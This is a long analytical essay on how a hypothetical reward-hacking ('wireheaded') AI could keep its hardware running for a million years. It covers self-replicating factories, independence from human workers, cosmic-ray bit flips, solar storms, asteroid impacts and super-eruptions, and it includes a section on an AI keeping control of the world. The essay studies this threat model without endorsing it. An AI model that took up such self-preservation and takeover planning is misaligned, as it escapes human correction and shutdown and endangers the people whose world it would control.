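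Earlier studies of manufacturing in space estimated that 90–96% closure was attainable. The remaining 4–10%, which engineers call "vitamin parts", would come from Earth and might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These parts are light, so a factory could make 96% of its own mass and still be unable to make chips. Without deliveries, it would last only as long as its stock of chips, which would age even in storage.

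Materials present a similar problem. The study group calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each ton of its own components. Complete closure would take 45 tons of soil for the group's own design, which used 18 elements, and almost 3,000 tons for the mix of 84 elements that American industry used, because some of those elements are so rare in lunar soil. In both cases, 2 to 14 tons would be enough for 90% closure, so a factory that can do without the rarest elements has to process much less soil.

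Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has taken this simplification much further. *Are self-replicating machines feasible?*, a paper hosted by Carleton, returns to the NASA factory and asks whether it could supply all the materials it needs. Ellery's own minimal design uses a short list of materials, a single electrochemical process to extract metals, and 3D printers to make all the parts. Its two key components are the electric motor, which can drive any moving machine, and the vacuum tube, which can do the computing. In slides for NASA, Ellery also uses motors as flywheels to store energy and tubes to convert it, so the factory needs fewer kinds of part. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) concludes that it is feasible to make vacuum tubes on the Moon, but not transistors.

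According to Freitas and Gilbreath's volume, the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown". That is still true, and nobody has built a machine system that makes all of its own parts.

### How soon AI could do without human workers

Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This includes its chips and power plants, the factories that make them, and the robots that run everything. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

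*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Lee's median estimate is that AI will stop needing humans in 50 years. He gives this less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently keep the world's AI systems going.

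Much of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks they mainly lack intelligence, and that AI progress will supply it. Lee is at least as worried about durability, and gives the example of a robot that must return to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. A system that has to maintain itself would eventually fail if keeping one robot running for a week took more than a week of robot labour, including the work of making its parts. The fleet would shrink however large it was at the start.

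Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of workers who knew which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong would be gone. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on many of these jobs by then, because doing so is profitable, and that a capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

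The exact date matters little to a wireheaded AI planning a million years ahead, provided that it can keep human workers or use stored spare parts until then. Humans who no longer threaten the AI might still run its factories, and Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly keep control of the world while relying on people for physical work. It would be a bigger problem if the answer were "never", as Lee thinks possible, because the AI would then depend on human workers for as long as it existed.

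### Three ways to keep the hardware running

The AI could get replacement parts from a stockpile, a minimal factory or a full modern industry. The estimates below are rough, and the size of the minimal factory is the hardest to determine.

| Design | Footprint | Lifetime | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile with a small dormant system | A warehouse at each site | About 1,400 years with a million spares that keep for 100 years on average | Ageing that affects every spare |
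| Minimal factory with cruder hardware | Between a 100-ton plant and an industrial town, plus a mine | No fixed limit if closure is complete | Any essential part that it cannot make |
| Full modern industry with duplicates | Thousands of plants on several continents, and millions of robots | No fixed limit | Choke points with no duplicate, and flaws in shared designs |

The stockpile lasts longer if the AI switches off most of its hardware. A chip with no current suffers no electromigration, and cold slows most other forms of decay. If cold storage raised the average shelf life to 1,000 years, a million spares would last about 14,000 years. Whether the AI would accept long periods of dormancy depends on how it counts time. It loses reward for every year switched off if it adds up reward by the calendar, but not if it counts only the steps in which it runs.

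Fourteen thousand years is still very short for an agent that plans a million years ahead. The stockpile would be more useful as a backup in case the factories fail. A thousand spares could keep the AI running for centuries after its last factory failed, which is probably long enough to rebuild one, even if Lee is right that a restart takes decades.

The minimal factory would last longer, but the AI might not be able to run on the hardware that factory makes. ENIAC, a vacuum-tube computer completed in 1945, performed about 5,000 additions per second. A network that uses all of its two trillion parameters needs roughly four trillion operations to produce one word, so ENIAC would take about 25 years per word. Ellery's tubes would form neural circuits that work in parallel, which helps, but the AI would still need an enormous number of tubes.

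Older kinds of transistor look like a better compromise. Intel's 486 processor of 1989 had features about a thousandth of a millimetre wide and could carry out some 20 million instructions a second. A thousand of them would need a little over three minutes per word, not counting the time to fetch data from memory. About eight million memory chips of the same period would hold the four terabytes. The computer would be large and slow, but many natural hazards would give the AI plenty of time to think. Its larger features would also tolerate more wear. The AI would still need pure silicon, clean rooms and lithography, but the lamps and lenses would be much easier to make than today's. It is uncertain how much shorter this supply chain could be, and it is probably well beyond the capacity of the 100-ton lunar factory.

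The mine could be small. A factory the size of NASA's that replaced ten tons of parts a year would need 450 tons of lunar soil annually to supply its 18 elements. Without recycling, a million years of mining would leave a pit 100 metres deep covering about three square kilometres. If the factory needed the 84 elements that American industry uses, the pit would cover about 200 square kilometres. Richer ores on Earth and recycling old parts should reduce both figures.

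The full industry would let the AI keep modern chips, but it would be enormous. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, a robot that works around the clock replaces about four full-time workers. If 40 million people now sustain the world's AI systems, ten million robots could do their work. One wireheaded AI would need far fewer chips than the whole world does, but nearly as many kinds of machine, so it could still need millions of robots.

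A duplicate industry would also have to be complete. A second chip factory on another continent adds little protection if both factories depend on the same plant for a particular chemical. The current supply chain has more than 50 choke points, so the AI would have to build many industries in places that don't have them now.

### Would upkeep spread the AI across the Earth?

If the AI kept using advanced chips, it would need a very broad industrial base, which today covers much of the world. At first, upkeep alone might lead the AI to take over the planet's industry, since a newly dominant AI would have little choice but to keep existing mines and factories running.

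However, the supply chain is spread out mainly because countries and companies have specialized, and a chip doesn't have to cross 70 borders to work. According to Evertiq's article, it is virtually unfeasible for any one country to bring the whole chain home without massive investment and many years of coordination. An AI with ten thousand years to work on its defence could manage both. It could put the factories in one region, which would make them easier to inspect and repair.

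Mines are harder to move because they have to be where the ore is. Lee points out that if the system needs a resource from a mine in Chile, something has to do the work in Chile. But metals keep indefinitely and the AI needs only small amounts, so it could mine the rarer ones once, store them and recycle them. It could also use the metal humanity leaves behind. Nearly all of the roughly 800 million tons of copper ever mined is still in buildings, infrastructure and equipment, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 1*.

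So upkeep justifies a broad industrial base if the AI keeps using advanced chips, but a much smaller one if it can simplify its hardware. Wear does not require duplicates on several continents in either case, since those protect against regional disasters.

Upkeep is also a reason to stay on Earth for a long time. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) argues that machines could build an independent industry in space in stages, perhaps over decades to a century. In the early stages, that industry would depend on Earth for precision components, specialized tools and replacement parts. A wireheaded AI that moved its reward channel into space during those stages would depend on deliveries from Earth for repairs.

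### Why upkeep sets a floor

An industry that maintains itself has to replace a certain fraction of its machines each year, so the work of replacement is proportional to the number of machines it has. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has used American industrial data to work out how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work. He was studying growth, but his figures also imply that upkeep would take little of that economy's productive capacity.

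In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) starts from government tables of what every industry buys from every other and what equipment and buildings each industry holds. Together, these tables show how much steel, machinery and electricity it takes to produce more of them, and therefore how fast the whole system can reproduce itself. Binder concludes that physical output could double roughly every year with existing production methods. The detailed version, in *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, gives growth rates of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, or doubling times between 1.2 years and nine months.

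In the same data, equipment loses 10–20% of its value each year and structures lose 2–4%. With about half of the capital in each, the average is about 9%. Treating the economy as a single industry, the share of its investment that goes to replacement when it grows at full speed is

wear rate / (wear rate + growth rate),

which comes to 13% at the lower growth rate and 9% at the higher one. An automated industry could therefore stand still on roughly a tenth of the capacity that it would need to grow as fast as possible. The true share is probably lower, because part of the measured loss is obsolescence, and a system that never upgrades has no obsolete machines.

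These tables cannot show how small the industry could become. The model has only about 400 sectors, and each can shrink smoothly, as if half a factory could make half as many of everything. Readers of Binder's analysis also questioned whether chip production could expand so quickly, and Binder acknowledged that a larger sector might contain a hidden bottleneck. Slow expansion would not harm upkeep, but a missing machine could stop the whole industry.

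Above the minimum size, extra industry only adds to the parts that need replacing, because doubling the number of machines also doubles the number that wear out each year. An AI would do better to make its machines last longer. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* finds that an economy can grow faster by building cheaper, short-lived capital, but an AI that only wanted to maintain itself would do the opposite. Thick walls, slow motors and lightly loaded chips would wear out more slowly, so the AI would need less industry to replace them.

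An AI that always wants a little more safety, as Cohen expects, might still build a second or third factory, but as a backup in case of accidents, not because parts wear out. Running out of ore doesn't require growth either, because the AI can open a new mine and abandon the exhausted one.

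## Cosmic rays, solar storms and stellar explosions

An AI that makes its own spare parts still has to cope with radiation from space. Fast particles constantly strike every computer on Earth, and occasionally the Sun or another star produces far more of them. Most of the damage is small and random, so the AI can repair it from spare copies. But a large solar storm can affect several continents at once, so it could cause a common-mode failure even across well-separated sites.

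### What a particle does to a chip

A cosmic ray is an atomic nucleus, usually a single proton, travelling at close to the speed of light. When it hits the upper atmosphere, it breaks up other nuclei, and the fragments break up still more nuclei. Near the ground, neutrons are the fragments that matter most to electronics.

A charged particle that passes through a memory cell knocks electrons loose, and if the cell collects enough of them, a stored 1 becomes a 0 or the reverse. *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025) explains that a neutron, which has no charge, does this indirectly by hitting a nucleus in the chip and releasing charged fragments. Engineers call the flipped bit a single-event upset. The cell still works, and writing the right value back repairs the error. One particle can also flip several neighbouring cells, which may be too many for an error-correcting code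 to fix, so designers often store the bits of one word apart from each other.

Other strikes can do permanent damage. In latch-up, charge freed by the particle opens a path for current straight through the chip, which can burn out unless something cuts the power quickly. *90 nm SRAM Static and Dynamic Mode Real-Time Testing at Concordia Station* reports latch-ups on the ground too, in ordinary memory chips at an Antarctic site with 9.8 times New York's neutron exposure.

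Radiation also ages chips gradually. Passing particles knock atoms out of place in the crystal and leave charge trapped in the transistors' insulating layers, which changes the voltage needed to switch the transistors. Engineers measure the total dose in rads, and one rad is a hundredth of a joule absorbed per kilogram. A sudden dose of 400 to 500 rads kills about half of people who go untreated.

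### Error rates at sea level and in the air

About 13 neutrons an hour pass through each square centimetre at sea level in New York, according to *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* (2023). *Trikarenos* (2024) reports 18,786 memory errors in a chip exposed to a beam that imitates these neutrons. Together, these results imply that a gigabyte of this memory at sea level would have one flipped bit about every 37 days. *Neutron induced strike* (2016) cites an older average error rate from working computers that is about ten times as high.

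A wireheaded AI would have to protect both the number that records its reward and the program that reads it. If the number takes up 32 bits of the same memory as the program, a neutron would corrupt it about once every 25 million years. Neutrons would flip four or five bits an hour in the program's four terabytes, but ordinary error correction can easily keep up with that.

Errors are much more common in the air. At 40,000 feet and high latitude, the neutron flux is about 500 times that in New York. For one programmable chip, this shortens the average time between upsets from 75 years to 1.8 months.

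### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down while cruising between Cancún and Newark. It lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) said its analysis showed that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The resulting recall covered around 6,000 aircraft, roughly half the Airbus fleet in service, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article from Belgium's solar data centre, SIDC.

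The Sun was probably not the cause, since SIDC notes that there was no solar particle storm that day. A cosmic ray from beyond the solar system is more likely, and Dyer, Ryden and colleagues also consider a cosmic ray the probable cause in *Space weather radiation impacts and mitigation for aircraft*.

Even the role of radiation is an inference. Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out everything except a particle strike. Official investigators were more cautious, and while the investigation was still open, the NTSB record listed the software design of a flight-control computer as a possible contributing factor. *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026), from the European aviation regulator EASA, names a malfunction of that computer as a possible factor and does not mention radiation.

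The fix was to go back to an earlier version of the software. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that software can matter so much because airliners do not use radiation-hardened chips, which are bigger, heavier, slower and more power-hungry. They rely mainly on majority voting between several computers. For the landing gear of the Airbus A380, Daniels and other developers also kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted. Daniels suspects that the new A320 software included a function that the other computers did not check.

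If that is right, a particle struck one aircraft, but the software update had made thousands vulnerable. A wireheaded AI's sites would be vulnerable in the same way if they all ran identical software.

### Particles and induced currents

Solar storms begin when the magnetic field above the Sun's surface suddenly rearranges itself. This can produce a flare (a burst of light) and a coronal mass ejection (a huge cloud of magnetized gas). It can also accelerate particles, mostly protons, to very high energies.

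The fastest particles reach Earth within an hour, which leaves little time to prepare. On 11 November 2025, a storm raised radiation at 40,000 feet to almost ten times its normal level, according to the University of Surrey's *World-first UK space weather probes capture biggest solar radiation spike* (2025). That storm was about 2% as strong as the largest on record, in February 1956. Dyer and colleagues expect a storm like the 1956 one every 50 to 70 years.

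| Place and conditions | Bit flips per gigabyte per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level, normal | 0.001 | *Trikarenos*, with New York's neutron flux |
| Flight altitude, normal | 10 | A 1996 flight experiment in Dyer and colleagues |
| Flight altitude, November 2025 storm | 60 | University of Surrey |
| Ground level, 1956-size storm | 2.7 | Dyer and colleagues |
| Flight altitude, 1956-size storm | 4,176 | Dyer and colleagues |

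These figures are for different types of memory, so only the large differences between them are meaningful. In a solar storm the size of the one in 1956, the air between an airliner and the ground reduces the error rate by a factor of about 1,500.

The gas cloud travels more slowly and does its damage through power lines. In November 2025, one reached Earth nearly 33 hours after the flare peaked, according to the times in ESA's *Lessons from the November 2025 solar storm*. When a cloud hits Earth's magnetic field, the field changes quickly and drives currents through the ground and long conductors. The voltage builds up over distance, so lines hundreds of kilometres long are most affected. Transformers are built for alternating current, and the nearly steady current from a storm can overheat them or trip the grid's safety systems. In March 1989, a storm blacked out Quebec for about nine hours.

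The AI can avoid most of this by generating power next to its computers, because the cables are then too short to pick up much voltage. It would also have about a day to disconnect its factories from any larger grid. Placing sites far apart is a weaker defence on its own, since one storm could disrupt grids on several continents.

### The 1859 storm and the tree rings

The most famous solar storm is the Carrington event of September 1859, named after the astronomer Richard Carrington, who saw the flare. Estimates of the flare's energy range from 4 × 10³² to about 7 × 10³³ ergs. The whole Sun gives off about 4 × 10³³ ergs every second. *Solar extreme events* (2015) notes that the Carrington event left no detectable trace in the tree-ring record, which suggests that it was not an especially large particle storm.

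Tree rings record much larger bursts of particles from space. These particles turn some of the nitrogen in the atmosphere into radiocarbon, a radioactive form of carbon that trees absorb. In 2012, Fusa Miyake and colleagues found a sharp rise in radiocarbon in the ring that a Japanese cedar grew in AD 775. Researchers have since found similar jumps, now called Miyake events, in other years.

Ice from both Greenland and Antarctica shows a spike in beryllium-10, a radioactive isotope, at the same date as the radiocarbon spike. Solar particles are the only known cause of both, as *Full Dynamical Model (SOCOL:14C-Ex) of 14C Atmospheric Production and Transport* (Golubenko, Usoskin and colleagues, 2026) explains. Some scientists first suspected a supernova or a gamma-ray burst, but gamma rays can make radiocarbon without making a measurable amount of beryllium-10.

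Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin (2026), in *Linking Solar Magnetism, Extreme Solar Particle Events and Stellar Superflares*, count seven confirmed extreme solar particle events and two candidates in 15,000 years, or roughly one every 1,500 years. The strongest, around 12,350 BC, was only 18% stronger than the one in AD 774–775, and they think this is probably close to the Sun's limit, though nine events are weak evidence for one. At the average rate, an AI planning a million years ahead should expect more than 600 such events, and some could be stronger than any in the record.

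A Miyake event would still do little to a well-designed computer on the ground. The particle storms behind these events were roughly 100 times as intense as the strongest that instruments have measured. As a crude estimate, multiplying the ground-level rate for a 1956-size storm by 100 gives 270 flips per gigabyte per hour, or about a million an hour in the AI's four terabytes. If the memory corrected itself once an hour, about one 64-bit word an hour would have two independent flips and need to be restored from another copy. Correcting it every minute would reduce that to about one word every two days.

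Satellites would suffer much more damage. Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin warn that such an event could instantly destroy the world's spacecraft, except perhaps those in low orbits near the equator. An AI that ran only on satellites in other orbits might therefore lose them all about once every 1,500 years, however many it had.

Earth's magnetic field also weakens greatly several times every million years, for a few thousand years each time. Several Miyake events could happen during one of these periods. Even low orbits would have less protection then, though the atmosphere would still shield the ground.

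### Superflares on other stars

Much larger flares occur on other stars. Vasilyev, Reinhold and colleagues (2024), in *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century*, used data from the Kepler space telescope, which measured each star's brightness every 30 minutes for about four years. They looked for sudden brightening in at least two consecutive measurements and used the images to check that the light came from the right star. Among 56,450 stars with temperatures and brightnesses close to the Sun's, observed for a combined total of about 220,000 years, they found 2,889 superflares on 2,527 stars. From this they estimate that a Sun-like star produces a flare of more than 10³⁴ ergs about once a century. Such a flare has at least ten times the energy of any solar flare since the start of the space age.

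It is much less certain that this rate applies to the Sun. According to the 2024 study, about 30% of flaring stars have a companion that might produce or trigger the flares, and flaring stars might differ from the Sun in some unknown way. The counts slightly support the second possibility. If every star had flared at the same average rate, chance would have spread the 2,889 flares over about 2,800 stars, more than were seen to flare, so some stars seem to flare more readily than others.

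Earlier studies of Kepler stars estimated rates between once every 500 years and once every 6,000 years. According to the 2024 study, its rate is higher partly because it included stars whose rotation periods nobody had been able to measure. These are often the quiet, slowly rotating stars that most resemble the Sun, so including them seems right.

Extrapolations from the Sun's own smaller flares give very different superflare rates. The 2024 study's extrapolation gives one about every 240 years, while another, from X-ray measurements of about 600 solar flares, gives an interval of more than a million years. *The Evolution of the Solar-Stellar Activity* (2020) argues that even the Sun's largest active regions can't produce a flare above 3 × 10³² ergs. That limit looks too low, because estimates for the flare of 28 October 2003 reach 7 × 10³² ergs.

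The tree rings contain far fewer large events than one superflare per century would suggest. *Placing the Solar System in its Astrophysical Context* (2025) reanalyses the Kepler data and finds an even higher rate among the stars most like the Sun, about one superflare every 30 years. It concludes from the missing radiocarbon that the Sun must flare much less often than those stars do. In the 2024 study, Vasilyev and colleagues offer another explanation, that superflares may rarely come with the particle storms that produce radiocarbon.

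This uncertainty matters much less to a wireheaded AI than it seems. A flare of 10³⁴ ergs releases about as much energy as the Sun normally gives off in 2.6 seconds, so its light would not harm a machine under a roof. The particles and the gas cloud could do damage, but the tree rings record large particle storms directly, so that record doesn't depend on knowing the flare rate.

### Google's chips in a proton beam

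Google's Project Suncatcher has studied whether to run AI on solar-powered satellites. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports the first published radiation test of a chip like Google's Trillium TPU, an AI processor. The researchers put the chip and its server in a beam of 67 MeV protons. They estimated that in the planned orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, a chip would receive about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission.

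The chips tolerated the total dose well. Their high-bandwidth memory first showed irregularities after 2,000 rad, equivalent to about 13 years in orbit. All the other tests still ran correctly at 15,000 rad, the largest dose tried, which would take a century to build up in orbit. Because the beam delivered years of radiation quickly, the test could not show how radiation damage would combine with ordinary wear over those years.

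Flipped bits were a bigger problem. The processor made a silent error, meaning a wrong result with no warning, about once per 17 rad, or about once every six weeks in orbit. The median defective processor in Google's data centres on Earth makes one about every 50 days, so every chip in orbit would be roughly as unreliable as a defective chip on the ground. A site in orbit with 1,000 chips would see a silent error about every hour. Once per 44 rad, or between three and four times a year per chip, the memory also had an error that its error-correcting codes could not fix.

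Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the silent errors are probably acceptable when a finished model answers questions, but they want more research on training. This puts a wireheaded AI in a fairly good position, because it mostly has to run an existing program. Errors from particle strikes are also easier to outvote than those from manufacturing defects, since particles hit chips at random and are very unlikely to cause the same error in two of them.

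Repair would be harder in orbit than on Earth, where a technician replaces a failed TPU. The Google team's simplest solution is to launch spares, and the team leaves tests in orbit for later. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) still describes the reliability of off-the-shelf hardware in space as uncertain, and recommends several layers of protection, including memory correction, duplicated calculations and saved checkpoints.

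Radiation-hardened chips are an alternative, but *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rejects them for commercial use because they are expensive, slower and several generations behind. An AI with plenty of time might accept these drawbacks. However, it could not assume that old chip designs resist radiation just because they are simple. According to the Google paper, sensitivity to particle strikes fell as transistors shrank, until the most recent generations.

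### Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts

Exploding stars are a much rarer danger. Astronomers commonly estimate that a supernova would seriously harm life on Earth if it were within about 25 to 30 light-years, and expect one that close once or twice in a billion years. A gamma-ray burst is a narrow beam of radiation, typically from a collapsing massive star or two merging neutron stars. If the beam pointed at Earth, it could do similar harm from several thousand light-years away. This might happen every few hundred million years, but the estimate depends heavily on how narrow the beams are and how often galaxies like ours produce them.

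The gamma rays would do harm mainly by depleting the ozone layer. Almost none of them would reach the ground, because the atmosphere contains as much matter as a layer of water ten metres deep. But they would create nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone, which would let more of the Sun's ultraviolet light reach plants and plankton. A machine doesn't need food, and a roof would shield it from the ultraviolet light.

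A nearby supernova could also raise cosmic-ray levels for thousands of years. That would cause more bit flips at the surface, but the rock that stops ordinary cosmic-ray neutrons would also stop the extra ones.

Spreading through the solar system would give little protection against either kind of explosion. A gamma-ray beam from thousands of light-years away would be much wider than the solar system, so it would hit Earth, Mars and the asteroids together. The AI would have to send copies very far away to get them outside the beam. Shielding them with rock would be much easier. Most bursts last seconds or minutes, so the whole planet would shield a site on the far side of the Earth.

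### Underground or in orbit

Each 1.4 metres or so of rock removes about nine-tenths of the cosmic-ray neutrons that reach it, so five metres reduces them several thousandfold. Muons, another kind of particle in cosmic-ray showers, go much deeper, but they flip far fewer bits.

Digging deeper soon stops reducing errors, because chips contain their own source of them. *Soft-errors induced by terrestrial neutrons and natural alpha-particle emitters* explains that traces of radioactive material in a chip or its packaging emit alpha particles, which can flip bits. *Combined altitude and underground real-time SER characterization of CMOS technologies* describes tests of memory chips on a French mountain plateau at 2,252 metres and in a tunnel under 1,700 metres of rock, designed to separate errors caused by these impurities from those caused by cosmic rays. Beyond a few metres of rock, the AI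 would gain more from purer materials than from further digging.

Natural radioactivity in the surrounding rock would give the chips a dose of about 0.1 rad a year. At that rate, Google's memory would take about 20,000 years to accumulate the dose at which it began to behave irregularly, and the AI would have replaced it long before then. The AI could therefore protect its reward channel with three modest underground sites, each with its own power supply. Factories and solar panels would remain exposed on the surface, but the AI could shut them down during a storm and repair them afterwards.

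An AI in orbit could survive a disaster that ruined Earth's whole surface, but it would lose the atmosphere's protection from radiation and most opportunities for repair. Google's planned satellites would pass near the poles, where Earth's magnetic field gives the least protection, so they would probably not survive a Miyake event.

The AI could bury its computers on the Moon instead. In samples from the Apollo missions, most traces of lower-energy solar particles are in the top few centimetres of soil and rock. Stopping cosmic rays would take several metres of soil, much as on Earth. The AI would need digging machines on the Moon and either an industry there to maintain them or regular deliveries from Earth. Burial would make a lunar copy about as safe from radiation as one on Earth, so radiation alone is no reason to build it.

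## Asteroid and comet impacts and giant eruptions

A few metres of rock protect a computer from almost all radiation, but not from a direct asteroid impact. Large impacts and eruptions can also darken the sky and ruin factories around the world, so they could cause a common-mode failure even if the AI's sites are on different continents. Whether they give a wireheaded AI a reason to leave Earth depends on how often the worst ones happen and whether a buried machine would survive them.

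### How often asteroids hit

Large impacts are too rare to count directly, so astronomers estimate how many asteroids come near Earth's orbit and how often one should hit. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model that corrects for the asteroids telescopes miss, estimates that about 20,000 of these asteroids are wider than 140 metres and 830 are wider than a kilometre. An asteroid wider than 140 metres hits Earth every 19,000 to 24,000 years on average, and one wider than a kilometre every 570,000 to 660,000 years. Asteroids wider than five kilometres hit 16 to 32 times in a billion years.

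Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated the orbits of five million asteroids over 150 years and found three that hit Earth. The chance per asteroid per year is therefore

3 / (5,000,000 × 150) = 4 × 10⁻⁹.

With an estimated 22,800 asteroids wider than 140 metres, the simulation's three hits imply one impact about every 11,000 years, nearly twice the rate in *NEOMOD 3*. But three hits are a very small sample. If the true rate were half as high, a simulation of this size would still produce three or more hits about a fifth of the time.

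Estimating how often Earth is hit by asteroids about ten kilometres across, the size that probably killed the dinosaurs, requires extrapolation. In *NEOMOD 3*, the average interval between impacts grows by a factor of 50 to 100 as diameter increases from one to five kilometres. If it keeps growing at the same pace, a ten-kilometre asteroid should hit every 170 to 460 million years, or very roughly every 250 million.

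An asteroid about 50 metres wide can destroy a city. The counts in *NEOMOD 3* imply that there are roughly 90,000 near-Earth asteroids at least this large and that one hits Earth about every 5,000 years, although other common estimates are closer to every 1,000 years.

Astronomers have found most of the large near-Earth asteroids but a smaller share of the small ones. They think they already know every one in the ten-kilometre class. NASA lists 874 discoveries wider than a kilometre, with about 50 still to find, so the search is about 95% complete. The 874 already exceed the best estimate of the total in *NEOMOD 3*, because astronomers infer most sizes from brightness. Above 140 metres, NASA counts 11,373 discoveries and about 14,000 still to find, or 45% complete. According to The Watchers, surveys have found only about 30% of those between 100 and 300 metres. For 50-metre asteroids, the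 share must be below half, since the *Newsletter June 2026* (2026) from ESA's NEO Coordination Centre lists only 41,799 known near-Earth asteroids of any size.

None of the known asteroids has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth soon. Nugent and colleagues note that one could therefore reduce the estimated impact rate by the share of asteroids already found, which they put at 38–55%. An AI planning a million years ahead could not do this, because astronomers can usually predict an asteroid's orbit for only a century or so. Over millions of years, most of today's near-Earth asteroids will hit the Sun or a planet, or leave the region, and new ones will arrive from the asteroid belt. The AI would have to keep updating its catalogue for as long as it wanted protection.

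### How often the largest volcanoes erupt

Volcanologists define the magnitude of an explosive eruption as the base-ten logarithm of the erupted mass in kilograms, minus seven. A magnitude 8 eruption, or super-eruption, therefore produces at least 10¹⁵ kilograms (a trillion tonnes) of material, and each step down the scale means a tenth as much.

Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018) estimate in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* that an eruption of magnitude 8 or more happens every 17,000 years on average (95% range 5,200 to 48,000). For magnitude 7, they estimate 1,200 years (680 to 2,100). As of 2025, volcanologists still quoted roughly 20,000 years between the very largest eruptions.

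This is much shorter than the 45,000 to 714,000 years that Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer (2004) had estimated for magnitude 8 in *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth*. They used 42 known eruptions from the past 36 million years, but erosion and later rock have hidden many others. Rougier and colleagues looked only at the last 100,000 years and used the more common, smaller eruptions to help estimate the rate of the largest. Their estimate partly depends on about eight eruptions that nobody has found, because the record contains four between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5 and their curve implies about three times as many.

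If super-eruptions happened once every 17,000 years, there would have been about 2,100 in 36 million years, and geologists would know of only 2% of them. They may have missed the rest, or the last 100,000 years may have been unusually active, so the rate over millions of years is much less certain than the published range suggests.

Explosive eruptions seem to have a maximum size. The largest known, in Colorado about 28 million years ago, had a magnitude of 9.2, and Rougier and colleagues put the limit at 9.3. Flood basalts can release far more material in total because they pour out lava over hundreds of thousands of years. They happen about every 20 to 30 million years. Lava could bury a site, but the AI would have plenty of time to move it. The main problem would be a long period of polluted air and altered climate.

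### The chance of at least one event

If events happen at random at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in a given period is

1 − exp(−rate × time).

Kilometre-wide asteroids hit Earth about once every 600,000 years. The expected number of impacts is the rate multiplied by the time, which is 10,000 / 600,000 = 0.017 over 10,000 years and 1.7 over a million years. The chance of at least one impact is 1 − exp(−expected number), or about 1.7% over 10,000 years and 81% over a million. The table gives these chances for the other events, with the expected number of events in brackets.

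| Event | Average interval in years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | 100 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid over 50 m | 5,000 | 86% (2) | ~100% (200) | ~100% (20,000) |
| Asteroid over 140 m | 21,000 | 38% (0.48) | ~100% (48) | ~100% (4,800) |
| Asteroid over 1 km | 600,000 | 1.7% (0.017) | 81% (1.7) | ~100% (170) |
| Asteroid over 5 km | 42 million | 0.02% (0.00024) | 2.4% (0.024) | 91% (2.4) |
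| Asteroid over 10 km | 250 million | 0.004% (0.00004) | 0.4% (0.004) | 33% (0.4) |
| Eruption of magnitude 7 or more | 1,200 | ~100% (8.3) | ~100% (830) | ~100% (83,000) |
| Eruption of magnitude 8 or more | 17,000 | 44% (0.59) | ~100% (59) | ~100% (5,900) |

Uncertainty about how often super-eruptions happen matters most over short periods. The range given by Rougier and colleagues implies a 19–85% chance of one in the next 10,000 years. Over a million years, the choice of study hardly matters, because even the longest interval in the 2004 estimate implies a 75% chance. For the ten-kilometre asteroid, the extrapolated range implies a 20–44% chance of an impact over 100 million years.

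### What happens to machines

An impact destroys a buried site directly only if it lands nearby. If a kilometre-wide asteroid destroys everything underground within 50 kilometres, it affects about one part in 65,000 of Earth's surface, so a given site would be hit about once in 39 billion years. If a ten-kilometre asteroid destroys everything underground within 500 kilometres, a given site would be hit about once in 160 billion years. These distances are guesses, but even if they were three times as long, a direct hit would be very unlikely within 100 million years.

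Worldwide effects are a bigger problem. Nugent and colleagues list dust, fires, acid rain, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides among the possible results of a high-energy impact. Dust alone could block enough sunlight to stop photosynthesis, which would cause a mass extinction because nearly all animals depend on plants for food. A computer needs only electricity, and a colder climate would make it easier to cool, but its solar panels could produce almost nothing for months or even years.

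The AI could prepare for a long loss of sunlight by storing fuel. A site with 1,000 GPUs uses about a megawatt, and running it for two years would take around 50 kilograms of ordinary nuclear reactor fuel. The AI would need a reactor and spare parts as well. Geothermal power would also work in the dark, though good sites tend to be near volcanoes.

Equipment on the surface would do much worse. After the impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid or comet, debris falling back through the atmosphere could heat the air enough to start fires across much of the world. Fires and falling rock would damage power lines, solar panels and any robots left outside. The ground would shake hard even thousands of kilometres away, and tsunamis would flood factories near coasts.

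Volcanic ash is fine rock and glass that can damage almost every kind of machine. It blocks air filters and wears down moving parts. Wet ash conducts electricity, so it can cause short circuits across power grid insulators. A thick layer can bring down roofs, and even a thin one covers solar panels and makes roads and runways unusable. A super-eruption could spread ash over most of a continent.

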